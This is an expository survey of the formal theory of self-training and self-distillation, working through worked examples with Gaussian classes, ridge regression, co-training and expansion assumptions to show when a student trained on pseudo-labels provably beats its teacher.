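# When self-training provably improves a learner: the formal theories and their limits

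## Self-training and what a proof of improvement has to show

Self-training means training a model on labels or answers that a model produced, with no correct answers supplied. Usually, a first model learns from a small set of hand-labelled examples and then labels many unlabelled ones, and a second model trains on those labels as if they were right. In their survey *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) count it among the earliest methods of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to language models, which train on their own responses.

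The second model often turns out more accurate than the first, even though everything it learns about the right answers comes from the first, mistakes included. Theorists have proved that this improvement must happen under certain conditions. If none of these conditions holds, self-training produces no improvement.

### The loop on a small problem

Suppose a machine has to sort two equally common kinds of bean, A and B, by a single measurement x. The values of x follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for kind A and on 2 for kind B. The curves overlap, so no rule sorts every bean correctly. The best rule labels a bean B if x is above 1 and A otherwise, and it mislabels 15.9% of beans. This is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a given distribution.

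Someone labels a handful of beans by hand and trains a classifier on them. The sample is small and happens to be unrepresentative, so the classifier sets its cut at 1.5 and has an error of 18.8%. This classifier becomes the teacher, and it labels each of a million unlabelled beans A or B. These are pseudo-labels, meaning labels that a model predicts and that training then treats as correct. A new classifier, the student, trains on the million pseudo-labelled beans and becomes the teacher in the next round.

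The next cut depends on how the student learns. Suppose it computes the average x of the beans marked A and of those marked B, then cuts halfway between the two averages. The averages are 0.11 and 2.46, so the new cut is at 1.28 and the error drops to 16.8%. Another round brings the cut to 1.16 and the error to 16.2%. Later rounds move the cut toward 1, and no round uses any new correct labels. A model is a fixed point if another round of the same self-training leaves it unchanged. Here the fixed point is the cut at 1, which happens to be the best possible classifier.

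The teacher and student can also be the same model. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of a language model that is given a solution with the majority answer, and the student is the same model without that solution.

The bean figures assume an unlimited supply of unlabelled beans. A guarantee of that kind describes a student trained on the whole distribution, and a finite-sample guarantee must also state how many examples are enough. Theorists often prove the unlimited version first, then use standard generalisation bounds to extend it to a finite training set. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) does this for deep networks. The order matters there because the paper's key assumption, about which inputs lie close to one another, can hold for the distribution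 of all images and still fail on any actual training set, where hardly any two images are neighbours.

### Why copying changes nothing

If the student can instead reproduce any labelling, and is trained only to fit the pseudo-labels, a perfect fit means G(x) = T(x) for every x, where T(x) is the teacher's label and G(x) is the student's. The student then mislabels exactly the beans the teacher did, so its error is again 18.8%. Any cut, including the one at 1.5, is therefore a fixed point. So is the worst possible teacher, which labels every bean above x = 1 as A and every bean below it as B, and is wrong on 84.1% of beans. Amini and colleagues note that, in practice, an algorithm that pseudo-labels all the unlabelled data at once ends up with a classifier that performs just like the initial one, which is why the classical algorithm pseudo-labels only a portion in each round.

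Neural networks can reduce their self-training loss without becoming more accurate, as a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the work of Wei and colleagues explains. Networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability on the target label. A student can push this loss toward zero by scaling up the teacher's scores without limit, which raises its confidence but does not move the decision boundary. If the teacher gave a bean at x = 1.6 a 55% chance of being B, the student gives it nearly 100%.

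The same holds for a language model that trains on its own unfiltered samples. Training maximises the average log-probability of those samples, and with unlimited samples that average is highest when the student's distribution equals that of its teacher, the original model.

Every positive theorem must therefore add something to plain copying, and there are three main candidates. The first is a restricted or regularised student, such as the halfway rule, which can only draw the boundary that two averages determine. The second is structure in the unlabelled inputs, such as clumps of similar examples that share a class, which lets correct pseudo-labels outweigh wrong ones nearby. The expansion theorem of Wei and colleagues is of this type. The third is computation used for selection. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training cannot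 create information that the model lacks. But finding a language model's most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, even though scoring a given response is easy. Their procedure, called sharpening, draws many responses and trains the model on the highest-scoring one. It uses computation to bring out responses that the model already scored highly but seldom produced.

Each addition also assumes something about the world, and the assumption can be false. If kind A is nine times as common as kind B and the bell curves stay the same, the best cut moves to 2.10, with an error of 7.0%. The halfway student's rule corrected a mediocre teacher in the balanced problem, but when it starts here from a teacher with exactly the best cut, one round moves the cut to 1.39 and raises the error to 10.1%.

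### How little the inputs give on their own

In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál studied how much unlabelled data can help when nothing is assumed about how labels relate to inputs. Their semi-supervised learner knows the input distribution exactly, which is more than it could learn from any finite set of unlabelled examples. They asked how many labelled examples this learner needs, in the worst case over labellings, to come within ε of the error of the best classifier in a given class with probability at least 1 − δ.

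The simplest case Ben-David and colleagues study is a threshold on the real line, where some cut classifies everything correctly and positives lie below it. A purely supervised learner can place its cut at the highest positive example it has seen, and ln(1/δ)/ε labels are enough for it to reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner that knows the input distribution can instead place its cut between the highest positive and the lowest negative example, at the point that divides the probability in that gap in half. It then needs about ln(1/δ)/(2ε) labels, plus a small term. For an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the bounds are 300 and 185 labels. They also proved that for small ε no learner can do much better than the second bound, so exact knowledge of the input distribution saves at most about half the labels. When no cut is perfect, they again found at most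 a constant-factor saving, both for thresholds and for classifiers made of up to d intervals.

The proof rescales the line, stretching some parts more than others, so that the inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Thresholds remain thresholds and intervals remain intervals. Every smooth input distribution becomes the same uniform one, so learning is equally hard under all of them. Because the rescaling removes clumps and gaps in the unlabelled data, they don't help locate the cut unless something ties the labels to them.

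The theorems cover only thresholds and unions of intervals on the real line, under smooth distributions, though people often cite the result as if it were general. For other classes, Ben-David and colleagues only conjectured that some constant, which may depend on the class, bounds the saving.

Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, largely confirmed the conjecture for finite classes when some classifier in the class is perfect and the supervised learner is allowed twice the error. They also showed that no single constant works for all classes, because the saving can grow without limit as the classes get richer. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, measured the saving in a concrete case. Each input consists of n yes/no features, and the label equals one of them, but the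 learner doesn't know which. Suppose one feature behaves like a coin flip and all the others are almost always "no". A learner that knows this distribution has only two hypotheses worth telling apart, the coin-flip feature and "nearly always no", so the number of labels it needs does not depend on n. A learner without that knowledge keeps finding rare features that match the labels by accident, and the number of labels it needs grows with log n. But they also proved that unlabelled data save nothing for the class of all possible functions.

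These lower bounds cover self-training procedures that start from labelled examples. However, the bounds compare the best possible learners, so they leave plenty of room for improving a poor teacher, as the bean loop did. They also concern worst cases. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008) proved in *Unlabeled Data* that, for large classes of problems, semi-supervised learning significantly outperforms supervised learning with finite samples. In their slides, Singh and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the difference between unlimited and finite data. Unlabelled data become superfluous given enough labels, but with few labels a supervised learner fails on some problems where knowledge of the underlying components would reduce the error.

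Even a plausible assumption about how inputs relate to labels can mislead. A common one is that class boundaries run through sparse regions, which Ben-David and colleagues tested on the balanced mixture from the bean example. There the combined density of the two kinds peaks at x = 1, which is also where the best cut lies, so a student that seeks sparse regions would move away from the best cut. In another of their constructions, with one clean clump per class, the cut at the sparsest point has about twice the error of the best cut.

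### From word senses to language models

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) used the loop to decide which sense an ambiguous word has in a sentence. One example was "plant", which occurred 7,538 times and could mean a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky labelled the 82 occurrences that appeared with "life" as living things and the 106 that appeared with "manufacturing" as factories, which left 7,350 unlabelled. A classifier trained on these seeds learned other words that indicated the sense, such as "animal" and "equipment". It labelled the occurrences it was confident about and was retrained with them added to its training set, and this repeated until the unlabelled set stopped changing. Early errors could be undone, because an example returned to the unlabelled set if its probability fell below the confidence threshold.

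Across twelve words, the method reached 95.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled data. With an extra rule that a word keeps one sense within a document, it reached 96.5%, though the supervised classifier did not use that rule. Yarowsky explicitly described the two properties of language that linked inputs to labels and so let the method do more than copy its own labels. Nearby words strongly indicate a word's sense, and in his data a word that recurred within a document kept its majority sense there 99.8% of the time.

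Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, brought self-training to deep networks in a very simple form. At every update, the network's most probable class for each unlabelled image serves as the target, and the weight on these targets rises slowly from zero. With 100 labelled images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the error fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. Lee attributed the improvement to the sparse-boundary assumption, which seems to suit digits better than beans.

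With language models, the emphasis moved to selecting which responses to train on. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that generate many responses, filter them and train on what remains. The methods differ in the filter. STaR, from 2022, kept reasoning that ended in the correct answer, so it relied on an answer key and is not self-training in the strict sense. Other methods kept the answer on which most samples agreed, or had the model judge its own responses. TTRL, a widely used later method, turns the majority vote into a reward. In the formula given by *Co-RL* (2026), a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the majority answer among the model's samples, and 0 otherwise.

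On a single question, a majority vote over a model's samples can only return the answer the model already favours. *DE-Venus* (2026) notes that samples from one model share errors, so the vote can reinforce a consistent mistake. Yet TTRL raised the majority-vote accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH-500 test from 66.4% to 85.2%, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions.

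Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation based on the parameters that all questions share. At practical batch sizes, a question's own training signal accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest comes from the other questions in the batch. Wrong votes therefore do harm only when their errors push the parameters in a common direction, which they did not do in the five models measured. In the first training batch of the main model, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, yet to a first approximation the update still raised the expected reward under the true answers on 82% of them. The network is again a restricted student, because it cannot change its answer to one question without affecting its answers to others. The benefit of this restriction is limited, since training on true answers still produced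 better results.

### Three meanings of "improve"

"Improvement" means different things in different self-training theorems. The most straightforward meaning is lower error on the true labels, which the bean loop achieved. A weaker meaning is higher confidence, where the model puts more probability on its own top answer. Accuracy and confidence often rise together. When Lee added pseudo-labels to the training of a network with 600 labelled digits, the test error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%, and the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over the classes, fell from 0.0317 to 0.0114. But the student that only scales up its teacher's scores becomes more confident without becoming more accurate.

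The third meaning is higher expected reward, which is the average score of responses drawn from the model. If the score comes from an answer key, expected reward is accuracy. In self-training, the score is a self-reward, computed from the model alone. Huang and colleagues mostly study the simplest self-reward, the log-probability that the base model (the model before self-training) gives to a response.

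Suppose a model gives three answers to a question probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and self-training moves all the probability to the top answer. Confidence in that answer rises from 50% to 100%, and the expected log-probability of a response under the base model rises from −1.03 to −0.69. The chance of a correct response doubles if the top answer is correct, but drops from 30% to zero if the correct answer is the one at 0.3. On a test where the top answer is correct for 60% of such questions and the answer at 0.3 is correct for the rest, single-sample accuracy rises from 42% to 60%, although the model's top answer has not changed on any question.

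A theorem about self-reward is thus a theorem about accuracy only if we also assume that the responses a model scores highest tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues keep this assumption separate from their proofs. They say it is unclear in advance whether any self-reward tracks performance on a task, and they rely on experiments to support the assumption.

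## Linear and kernel models: following the loop round by round

In the bean example, the learner had to find one number, the position of the cut. Suppose the machine now takes d measurements of each bean, and the two kinds scatter around opposite points +μ and −μ. By symmetry, the best boundary passes through the midpoint, so the learner only has to find which way the boundary should face. We can follow the loop exactly in this model, and much of the theory of repeated pseudo-labelling starts from it. Gaussian mixtures like this one also satisfy the expansion condition, which gives another way to prove similar results.

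### The update for two Gaussian classes

Each example is x = yμ + σz, where y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, z is standard normal noise in all d directions, and σ sets the size of the noise. A linear classifier is a direction β of length 1 that labels x by the sign of β·x. Let m be the length of μ and ρ the cosine of the angle between β and μ. At ρ = 1 the classifier is the best possible, at ρ = 0 it is no better than a coin flip, and at ρ = −1 it always gives the opposite of the best label. Along β, class +1 has mean ρm and standard deviation σ, so the error is ε = Φ(−ρm/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

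The student multiplies each input by its pseudo-label and takes the average. With true labels and unlimited data this average is μ itself. With the teacher's labels ŷ it has two parts:

- The first part is μ times the average of ŷy. That product is +1 when the teacher is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is 1 − 2ε.
- The second part is σ times the average of ŷz. The teacher's label depends on the noise only through its component along β, so the noise in all other directions averages to zero. Along β it doesn't, because noise that pushes an example to the positive side also makes a positive label likelier. Integrating over the normal density φ gives 2φ(ρm/σ).

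The student's direction is therefore

(1 − 2ε)μ + 2σφ(ρm/σ)β.

The first term adds a component toward μ, and the second points in the same direction as the teacher. If the teacher is right more than half the time, the student's angle to μ is always smaller than the teacher's.

With m = σ = 1, the separation of the balanced beans, a teacher with ρ = 0.5 has an error of 0.309. The first update is 0.383μ + 0.704β, which has a cosine of 0.770 with μ and an error of 0.221. The second round raises the cosine to 0.937 and lowers the error to 0.174. The third lowers the error to 0.162, close to the Bayes error of 0.159. Near convergence, each round multiplies the remaining angle to μ by about 0.41.

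The best direction is a fixed point, and so is any direction with ρ = 0, since 1 − 2ε is then zero and the update returns β. But the fixed points at ρ = 0 are unstable, because one round multiplies a small ρ by about 1 + m²/σ², which is 2 in this example. A teacher with ρ = 0.01 is wrong 49.6% of the time, and eight rounds reduce the error to 17.1%.

Replacing β by −β reverses the update, so a teacher with negative ρ moves just as steadily in the opposite direction. From ρ = −0.5, the error rises from 0.691 to 0.779 to 0.826, approaching 0.841, and the loop converges to the best classifier with its labels swapped. With unlimited data, the unlabelled inputs therefore determine the line through μ and −μ, and the starting teacher determines only which end is positive.

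### Small batches move the resting point

Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, analysed the same averaging student with finite data. In a finite batch the noise in the other directions no longer cancels. If each round uses u fresh unlabelled examples per dimension, m is 1 and the dimension is large, the student's angle θ to μ satisfies

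cot θ = (1 − 2ε + 2σρφ) / (σ√(4φ²(1 − ρ²) + 1/u)),

with φ taken at ρ/σ. When u is unlimited, the term 1/u vanishes and the earlier recursion returns.

With finite u, even a perfect teacher produces an imperfect student, so the loop converges to a classifier worse than the best one. For σ = 1 and u = 1, it converges to a cosine of 0.60 and an error of 27.4%. With u = 10, the error is 16.9%. Below about u = 0.52, the fixed point at ρ = 0 becomes stable, and repeated rounds reduce even a good teacher to chance accuracy.

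These figures assume a new batch every round. Oymak and Gulcu also simulated a loop that reuses one batch, in 400 dimensions with 20 labelled examples. Repeating the loop on the same batch beat a single round, but three rounds on fresh batches could do noticeably better than many rounds on the same one. Their explanation is that a reused batch can lead the loop to a poor fixed point, which practitioners call confirmation bias.

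They also proved that rejecting examples close to the teacher's boundary can help. Suppose σ = 1, the teacher has ρ = 0.5, and the rule discards every example within distance 1 of the boundary, which is about 62% of them. With unlimited data, the formula shows that rejection slightly slows the loop, giving the student a cosine of 0.757 instead of 0.770. With one example per dimension, rejection helps a little, raising the cosine from 0.531 to 0.546. The remaining labels are more often correct, which matters when sampling noise is large, but the remaining examples are also more strongly selected along the teacher's own direction. These results fit Oymak and Gulcu's finding that the benefit is more noticeable when unlabelled data are scarce.

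### What the loop looks for in the inputs

A gap between two clusters strongly suggests where the classes divide. Oymak and Gulcu let the distance from the midpoint to an example's centre vary across examples, to see how much the loop relies on the gap. If that distance is the absolute value of a normal variable, the classes meet at the midpoint and the inputs form one Gaussian cloud, stretched along μ.

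On such a cloud, a student that fits the pseudo-labels by least squares learns nothing, even from unlimited data. Least squares multiplies the average of pseudo-label times input by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. For Gaussian inputs, that average is proportional to the covariance matrix times β, so the inverse cancels the covariance matrix and the student keeps the teacher's direction. Rejecting low-confidence examples doesn't change this. If the centres instead keep a minimum distance from the midpoint, the student improves. When the noise is small enough, the lower bound on the cotangent of the student's angle to μ grows exponentially in the squared ratio of that distance to the noise.

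Regularisation also restores the improvement, with no gap. Adding a ridge penalty on the squared length of the student's weights stops the matrices from cancelling fully. With σ = 1 and a penalty of 1, each round multiplies the cotangent by 4/3. The averaging student, which doesn't use the inverse matrix, multiplies it by 2. Both are close to power iteration, the standard way of finding a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying by the matrix.

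A regularised student finds μ here because the inputs vary most in that direction. In other data, the classes may not differ along the direction of greatest variation. Oymak and Gulcu illustrate a case where a gap separates the classes left from right, but a wider gap separates the top inputs from the bottom ones. Self-training on unlabelled data then favours the top-bottom split, which is wrong.

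### Gradient steps and hidden layers

*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) studies a loop closer to practice than averaging, which few practitioners use. In each round, the current classifier labels a small fresh batch, takes one gradient step on the logistic loss or a similar one, and rescales its weights to length 1. The rescaling prevents it from lowering the loss through confidence alone. The noise must be rotationally symmetric and single-peaked, with tails that are not too heavy, but it need not be Gaussian.

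They proved that if the starting classifier's error is below a certain constant, self-training on about d/τ² unlabelled examples (up to logarithmic factors) brings the error within τ of the Bayes error with high probability. The proof tracks the distance between the classifier and the direction of μ. Apart from sampling error, each step's pull toward μ is at least a constant times the squared sine of the angle between the classifier and μ, so the squared distance shrinks by a fixed fraction per step until sampling error is the larger effect. For well-separated classes, a number of labelled examples proportional to d is enough to find a starting classifier with error below the constant, however small τ is.

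The initial "weak learner" must already be almost perfect. For Gaussian noise, the constant limiting its error is at most about 0.16%, so the theorem does not cover the example with a Bayes error of 15.9%. The result about labelled examples requires class centres more than a hundred standard deviations from the midpoint. These figures probably reflect loose bounds more than real limits, because the averaging recursion improves from any positive ρ. Frei and colleagues also point out that clustering methods built for Gaussian mixtures need only about d/τ unlabelled examples to find the two groups, and labels only to name them.

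Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How does unlabeled data improve generalization in self-training?*, extended the analysis to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. The network predicts a number. Its inputs come from a single Gaussian centred at zero, so there are no clusters to discover, and a network of the same shape with weights W* produces the true labels without noise. The original labelled examples stay in the training loss in every round, so the loop is partly supervised.

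Let N be the number of labels available and N* the number that supervised learning needs to recover W*. If N is at least a quarter of N* and the start W₀ is close enough to W*, the loop converges to the neighbourhood of a weighted average, aW* + (1 − a)W₀, where a = 0 would mean merely copying W₀. The value of a grows with the weight on the true labels but cannot exceed √(N/N*). Extra unlabelled examples shrink the error term in proportion to one over the square root of their number, but they don't raise the limit on a. When N is half of N*, a is at most 0.71, and even with unlimited unlabelled data the guarantee allows a final distance to W* of up to 59% of the starting distance.

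By a second theorem, self-training converges to W* itself when N is only slightly below N*, so it saves a constant fraction of the labels. One experiment used 50,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Adding unlabelled images, up to 500,000 of them, raised test accuracy by as much as 7%, and the gains followed the predicted square-root law.

### A few large steps or many small ones

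Self-training can use hard pseudo-labels, which name a class, or soft ones, which keep the teacher's score. Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, found that which works better depends on how many rounds are available. In his model, the student minimises a loss with a ridge penalty on a fresh batch each round. He derived the formulas with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics with a step that lacks rigorous justification, so he calls most of them predictions. Simulations in 8,192 dimensions agreed with them.

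With few rounds, the best settings match the usual intuition: the student trains on confident examples with nearly hard labels and changes a lot each round. With many rounds, the best student uses soft labels and a tiny penalty λ, so it almost copies its teacher. With no penalty, it would copy exactly. Each round moves the classifier by an amount proportional to λ but adds noise with variance proportional to λ². Over 1/λ rounds, the total movement is substantial, while the accumulated noise variance is only proportional to λ.

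In the limit of small λ, the squared cosine M between the classifier and μ follows dM/dt = C·M(1 − M), where t is λ times the number of rounds. The only fixed points are M = 0 and M = 1, and if C stays positive any informative start moves to 1. For squared loss Takahashi solved the equation:

M(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/M₀ − 1)e^(−t/T)).

With balanced classes, m = σ = 1 and two unlabelled examples per dimension in each batch, the time scale T is 1. A cosine that starts at 0.5 then rises to 0.93 at t = 3, which takes 300 rounds if λ is 0.01. The averaging student with hard labels and batches of the same size stops improving at a cosine of 0.80. The slow loop can exceed 0.80, but it needs hundreds of batches.

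The squared-loss solution also shows why self-training improves the classifier. The penalty shrinks the weights in every direction, but most slowly along μ, where the inputs vary most. The weight vector therefore turns toward μ as its length decays to zero. With balanced classes, the decay doesn't affect accuracy, because the sign of β·x doesn't depend on the length of β.

This changes when the classes are unequal in size, because the classifier then needs a constant term to shift its boundary, and the penalty does not act on that term. As the weights shrink, the constant dominates, and the classifier eventually puts every example in one class. Takahashi proposed making the labels gradually harder, which counteracts the shrinking, and freezing the constant at its initial value. With both changes, self-training performed nearly as well as supervised learning with the same amount of truly labelled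 data, even when one class made up only a fifth of the examples.

### Refitting the same inputs

The same shrinkage occurs in self-distillation, where the teacher and student share an architecture and train on the same inputs. The first model fits the given labels, which may be noisy, and each later model fits the previous model's predictions. The decay to zero matters in regression because the error depends on the size of each prediction.

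In ridge regression, the labels on a fixed set of inputs split into components along the eigenvectors of a matrix of similarities between the inputs. A fit with penalty λ keeps a share d/(d + λ) of the component with eigenvalue d. Each later fit, trained on the previous fit's predictions, keeps the same share of what remains, so k fits keep (d/(d + λ))^k of the original component. With eigenvalues 10 and 1 and a penalty of 1, one fit keeps 0.909 and 0.5 of the two components, and five fits keep 0.62 and 0.03. Both shares approach zero as the number of fits grows.

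Suppose the noise-free labels have a component of 2 in the first direction and 0 in the second, and label noise adds a variance of 1 to each component. The expected squared error then has one part from lost signal and one from remaining noise.

| Fits | Share kept, eigenvalue 10 | Share kept, eigenvalue 1 | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw labels) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
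| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.001 | 1.51 | 0.15 | 1.66 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

The early fits remove noise in the weak direction while removing little of the signal. After the third, little of that noise is left, and further fits mostly remove signal. Three fits also give a lower error than any single ridge fit, which reaches about 0.87 at the best penalty, because repeating the fit widens the gap between the two shares more than raising the penalty does. But this improvement depends on where the signal lies. If the component of 2 were in the weak direction, even the first fit would raise the error, from 2.00 to 2.08.

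Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett proved the general version for kernel regression, which fits smooth nonlinear functions, in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020). The learner resets the penalty each round so that the training error equals a fixed tolerance. The predictions shrink every round, and after finitely many rounds they are so small that the zero function meets the tolerance and the solution collapses to zero. Mobahi et al. give a lower bound on the number of rounds before this happens. In their example, a curve fitted to 11 noisy points from a sine wave improved at first, then became too flat, and collapsed after four fits.

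They also ran more than ten rounds on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while test accuracy rose and later declined, as they expected from the theory. The theory does not strictly cover these networks, since it describes networks only in the limit of very large width.

For classification, *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2024) gives a formula with similar implications for wrong labels. After t rounds, the prediction for a training example is a mixture of its own given label with weight pᵗ, the average label of its true class with weight qᵗ − pᵗ, and a uniform guess with the remaining weight. Suppose p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, and in some class 60% of the labels are right while the rest all name one wrong class. At first, the prediction for a mislabelled example favours the wrong class. The weight on its given label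 shrinks fastest, and in the fourth round the correct class takes the lead, with 0.36 against 0.30 before the uniform part is added. Later rounds flatten the prediction without changing which class leads.

The Gaussian loop and the ridge loop end in different places because the Gaussian loop trains each round on hard pseudo-labels, while self-distillation in the ridge loop trains on the previous round's shrunken predictions. A hard pseudo-label is always +1 or −1, however small the teacher's score, so every round restores the scale and only the direction changes. Rescaling the predictions after every fit would turn the ridge loop into power iteration too, and it would converge to the direction with eigenvalue 10. Without rescaling, its only fixed point is the zero function, so self-distillation helps only if it is stopped in time.

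### Mixing the given labels back in

In practice the student often trains on a blend of the teacher's predictions, with weight ξ, and the given labels, with weight 1 − ξ. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, derived the exact error of such a student in ridge regression. As ξ rises from 0 to 1, the error from label noise falls and the error from lost signal grows. The best ξ increases with the noise and can exceed 1, which gives the labels negative weight. In the two-direction example the best ξ is about 1.76, and a single student trained with that value has an error of 0.81, lower than the error after three rounds of pure self-distillation.

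Das and Sanghavi saw the same pattern in classifiers trained with cross-entropy on top of pretrained networks. Values above 1 worked better on several datasets when 30% or 50% of the training labels were corrupted. A student trained only on the teacher's predictions gained nothing when the labels were clean, but more as corruption increased.

Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, let ξ differ from round to round. With well-tuned weights, an extra round then never hurts, because some choice of weights reproduces the result of fewer rounds. If the inputs span r independent directions (rank r) and the nonzero eigenvalues all differ, r rounds are enough to reach the lowest error that any reweighting of the directions allows. In the two-direction example, that lowest error is 0.80. They also constructed problems where the error after r rounds is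 smaller than after one round by a factor proportional to r, though the true signal in these problems lies entirely along the leading direction. On real regression datasets, squared error fell by up to 47%.

These gains come from varying the weights, and choosing them requires held-out labels. If ξ is instead a constant below 1, the ridge loop converges to an ordinary ridge fit with penalty λ/(1 − ξ). With ξ = 0.5 and a penalty of 1, the shares settle at 0.83 and 0.33, the same shares that a single fit with a penalty of 2 keeps.

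## Expansion: how a student corrects its teacher's errors

The averaging student improved on its teacher because its choice of boundary was restricted. A deep network can fit almost any labelling, so when it improves, there must be a different explanation. The expansion theory assumes that similar inputs nearly always belong to the same class, and that the student is trained to give them the same label. If a mislabelled input has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student can't give them all the same label and still agree with the teacher on every one. Disagreeing on the wrong label usually adds less to its training loss than disagreeing on the many correct ones.

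### Two views of one example

Blum and Mitchell introduced an early form of this idea, co-training, in 1998. It applies when every example has two separate sets of features, or views, and either view is enough to determine the label. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) illustrates it with web pages, where one view is the page's own text and the other is the text of the links that point to it. From a few labelled pages, a classifier that uses the link text might learn that "my advisor" usually leads to a faculty member's home page. It can then label new pages to train a second classifier that uses only the page's own text.

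Blum and Mitchell proved that co-training can raise a weak classifier's accuracy arbitrarily high if the two views are independent given the label, as *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) recounts. A short calculation shows why. Suppose there are two classes, and in each class the link-reading teacher is wrong on a share α of pages, with α below one half. The text-reading student is wrong on a share e. Independence means that the student errs equally often on the pages the teacher got right and on those it got wrong. The two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on a share

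α(1 − e) + (1 − α)e = α + (1 − 2α)e.

If the teacher mislabels α = 20% of the examples, a student with error rate e disagrees with it on 20% plus 0.6e of them. The disagreement is lowest when the student makes no errors, so one round of fitting the teacher's labels is enough. The student can't imitate the teacher's mistakes because nothing in the text indicates where they are.

Real views are rarely independent. Pages from one department, for example, may share both a style of text and a style of link. Balcan and colleagues therefore looked for a weaker condition. Let S₁ be the set of positive examples that the first classifier confidently recognises, and S₂ the same for the second. The distribution of positive examples is ε-expanding if, for every such pair of sets,

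Pr(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε · min{Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident)}.

The examples on the left are the useful ones, because one classifier can use them to teach the other. Co-training would stop without them, so some expansion is nearly necessary as well as sufficient.

In one example from Balcan and colleagues, the inputs in each view fall into clusters, and each positive cluster in one view occurs together with only three clusters in the other. A label then spreads from one cluster to three, from those to their partners, and so on. If the links between clusters form a well-connected graph, the labels reach the whole class after several rounds, whereas one round would be enough under independence. Balcan and colleagues proved that, if the initial classifiers confidently cover a share ρ of the examples, the number of rounds needed for a final error δ is at most proportional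 to (1/ε)(log(1/δ) + 1/ρ).

Their proof also assumes that neither classifier is ever confident and wrong. To relax this assumption, they let a share η of the links between clusters join a positive cluster to a negative one. Wrong labels then spread in the same way as right ones, only later, and expansion alone does not correct them. When the classes are equally common, their approximate equations predict that accuracy rises until the covered share of positives and the wrongly covered share of negatives add up to 1, then falls. Simulations with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view roughly matched this prediction at noise rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. In the equations, once a single negative is covered, the loop stops only when it labels everything positive.

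### Neighbourhoods, expansion and separation

Wei and colleagues extended the theory to explain how a student can correct its teacher's errors. They replaced the second view with small changes to the input and allowed some of the teacher's labels to be wrong.

Each input x has a transformation set B(x), which contains every point within a distance r of x or of an altered copy of x. The altered copies come from data augmentation, such as cropping a photograph, which should leave the class unchanged. Two inputs are neighbours if their transformation sets overlap. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains all neighbours of its members.

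A class satisfies (a, c)-expansion if every set V containing at most a fraction a of the class has a neighbourhood that is at least c times as probable as V or covers the whole class. Separation holds with parameter μ if the true label stays the same throughout B(x) for all but a fraction μ of inputs x. Expansion ensures that neighbourhoods connect the inputs within each class, while separation limits connections between classes.

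In the Gaussian example of Wei and colleagues, each class is a round cloud in d dimensions with a standard deviation of 1/√d in every direction. They set r to half a standard deviation, so neighbours lie within one standard deviation of each other. Of all sets with a given probability, the one that grows least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. We can therefore find the worst case by moving such a boundary outward by one standard deviation:

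| Share of the class in the set | Share in its neighbourhood | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 39% | 3.9 |
| 1% | 9% | 9.2 |

The class satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion, and smaller sets expand by more. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) includes this dependence in its definition by making c a function of the set's probability. It uses the example of a ball in d dimensions whose radius grows from l to l + 1, which multiplies the volume by ((l + 1)/l)ᵈ. In ten dimensions, the factor is 1,024 for l = 1 and only 2.6 for l = 10.

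Classes with more complicated shapes than a round cloud can also expand. In a second example, Wei and colleagues pass a Gaussian through a smooth map into a higher-dimensional space, which can bend the class into a curved surface. If the map stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most κ, multiplying the radius by κ preserves (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. Such a surface is a rough model of photographs, which occupy a thin, curved part of the space of all possible pixel values.

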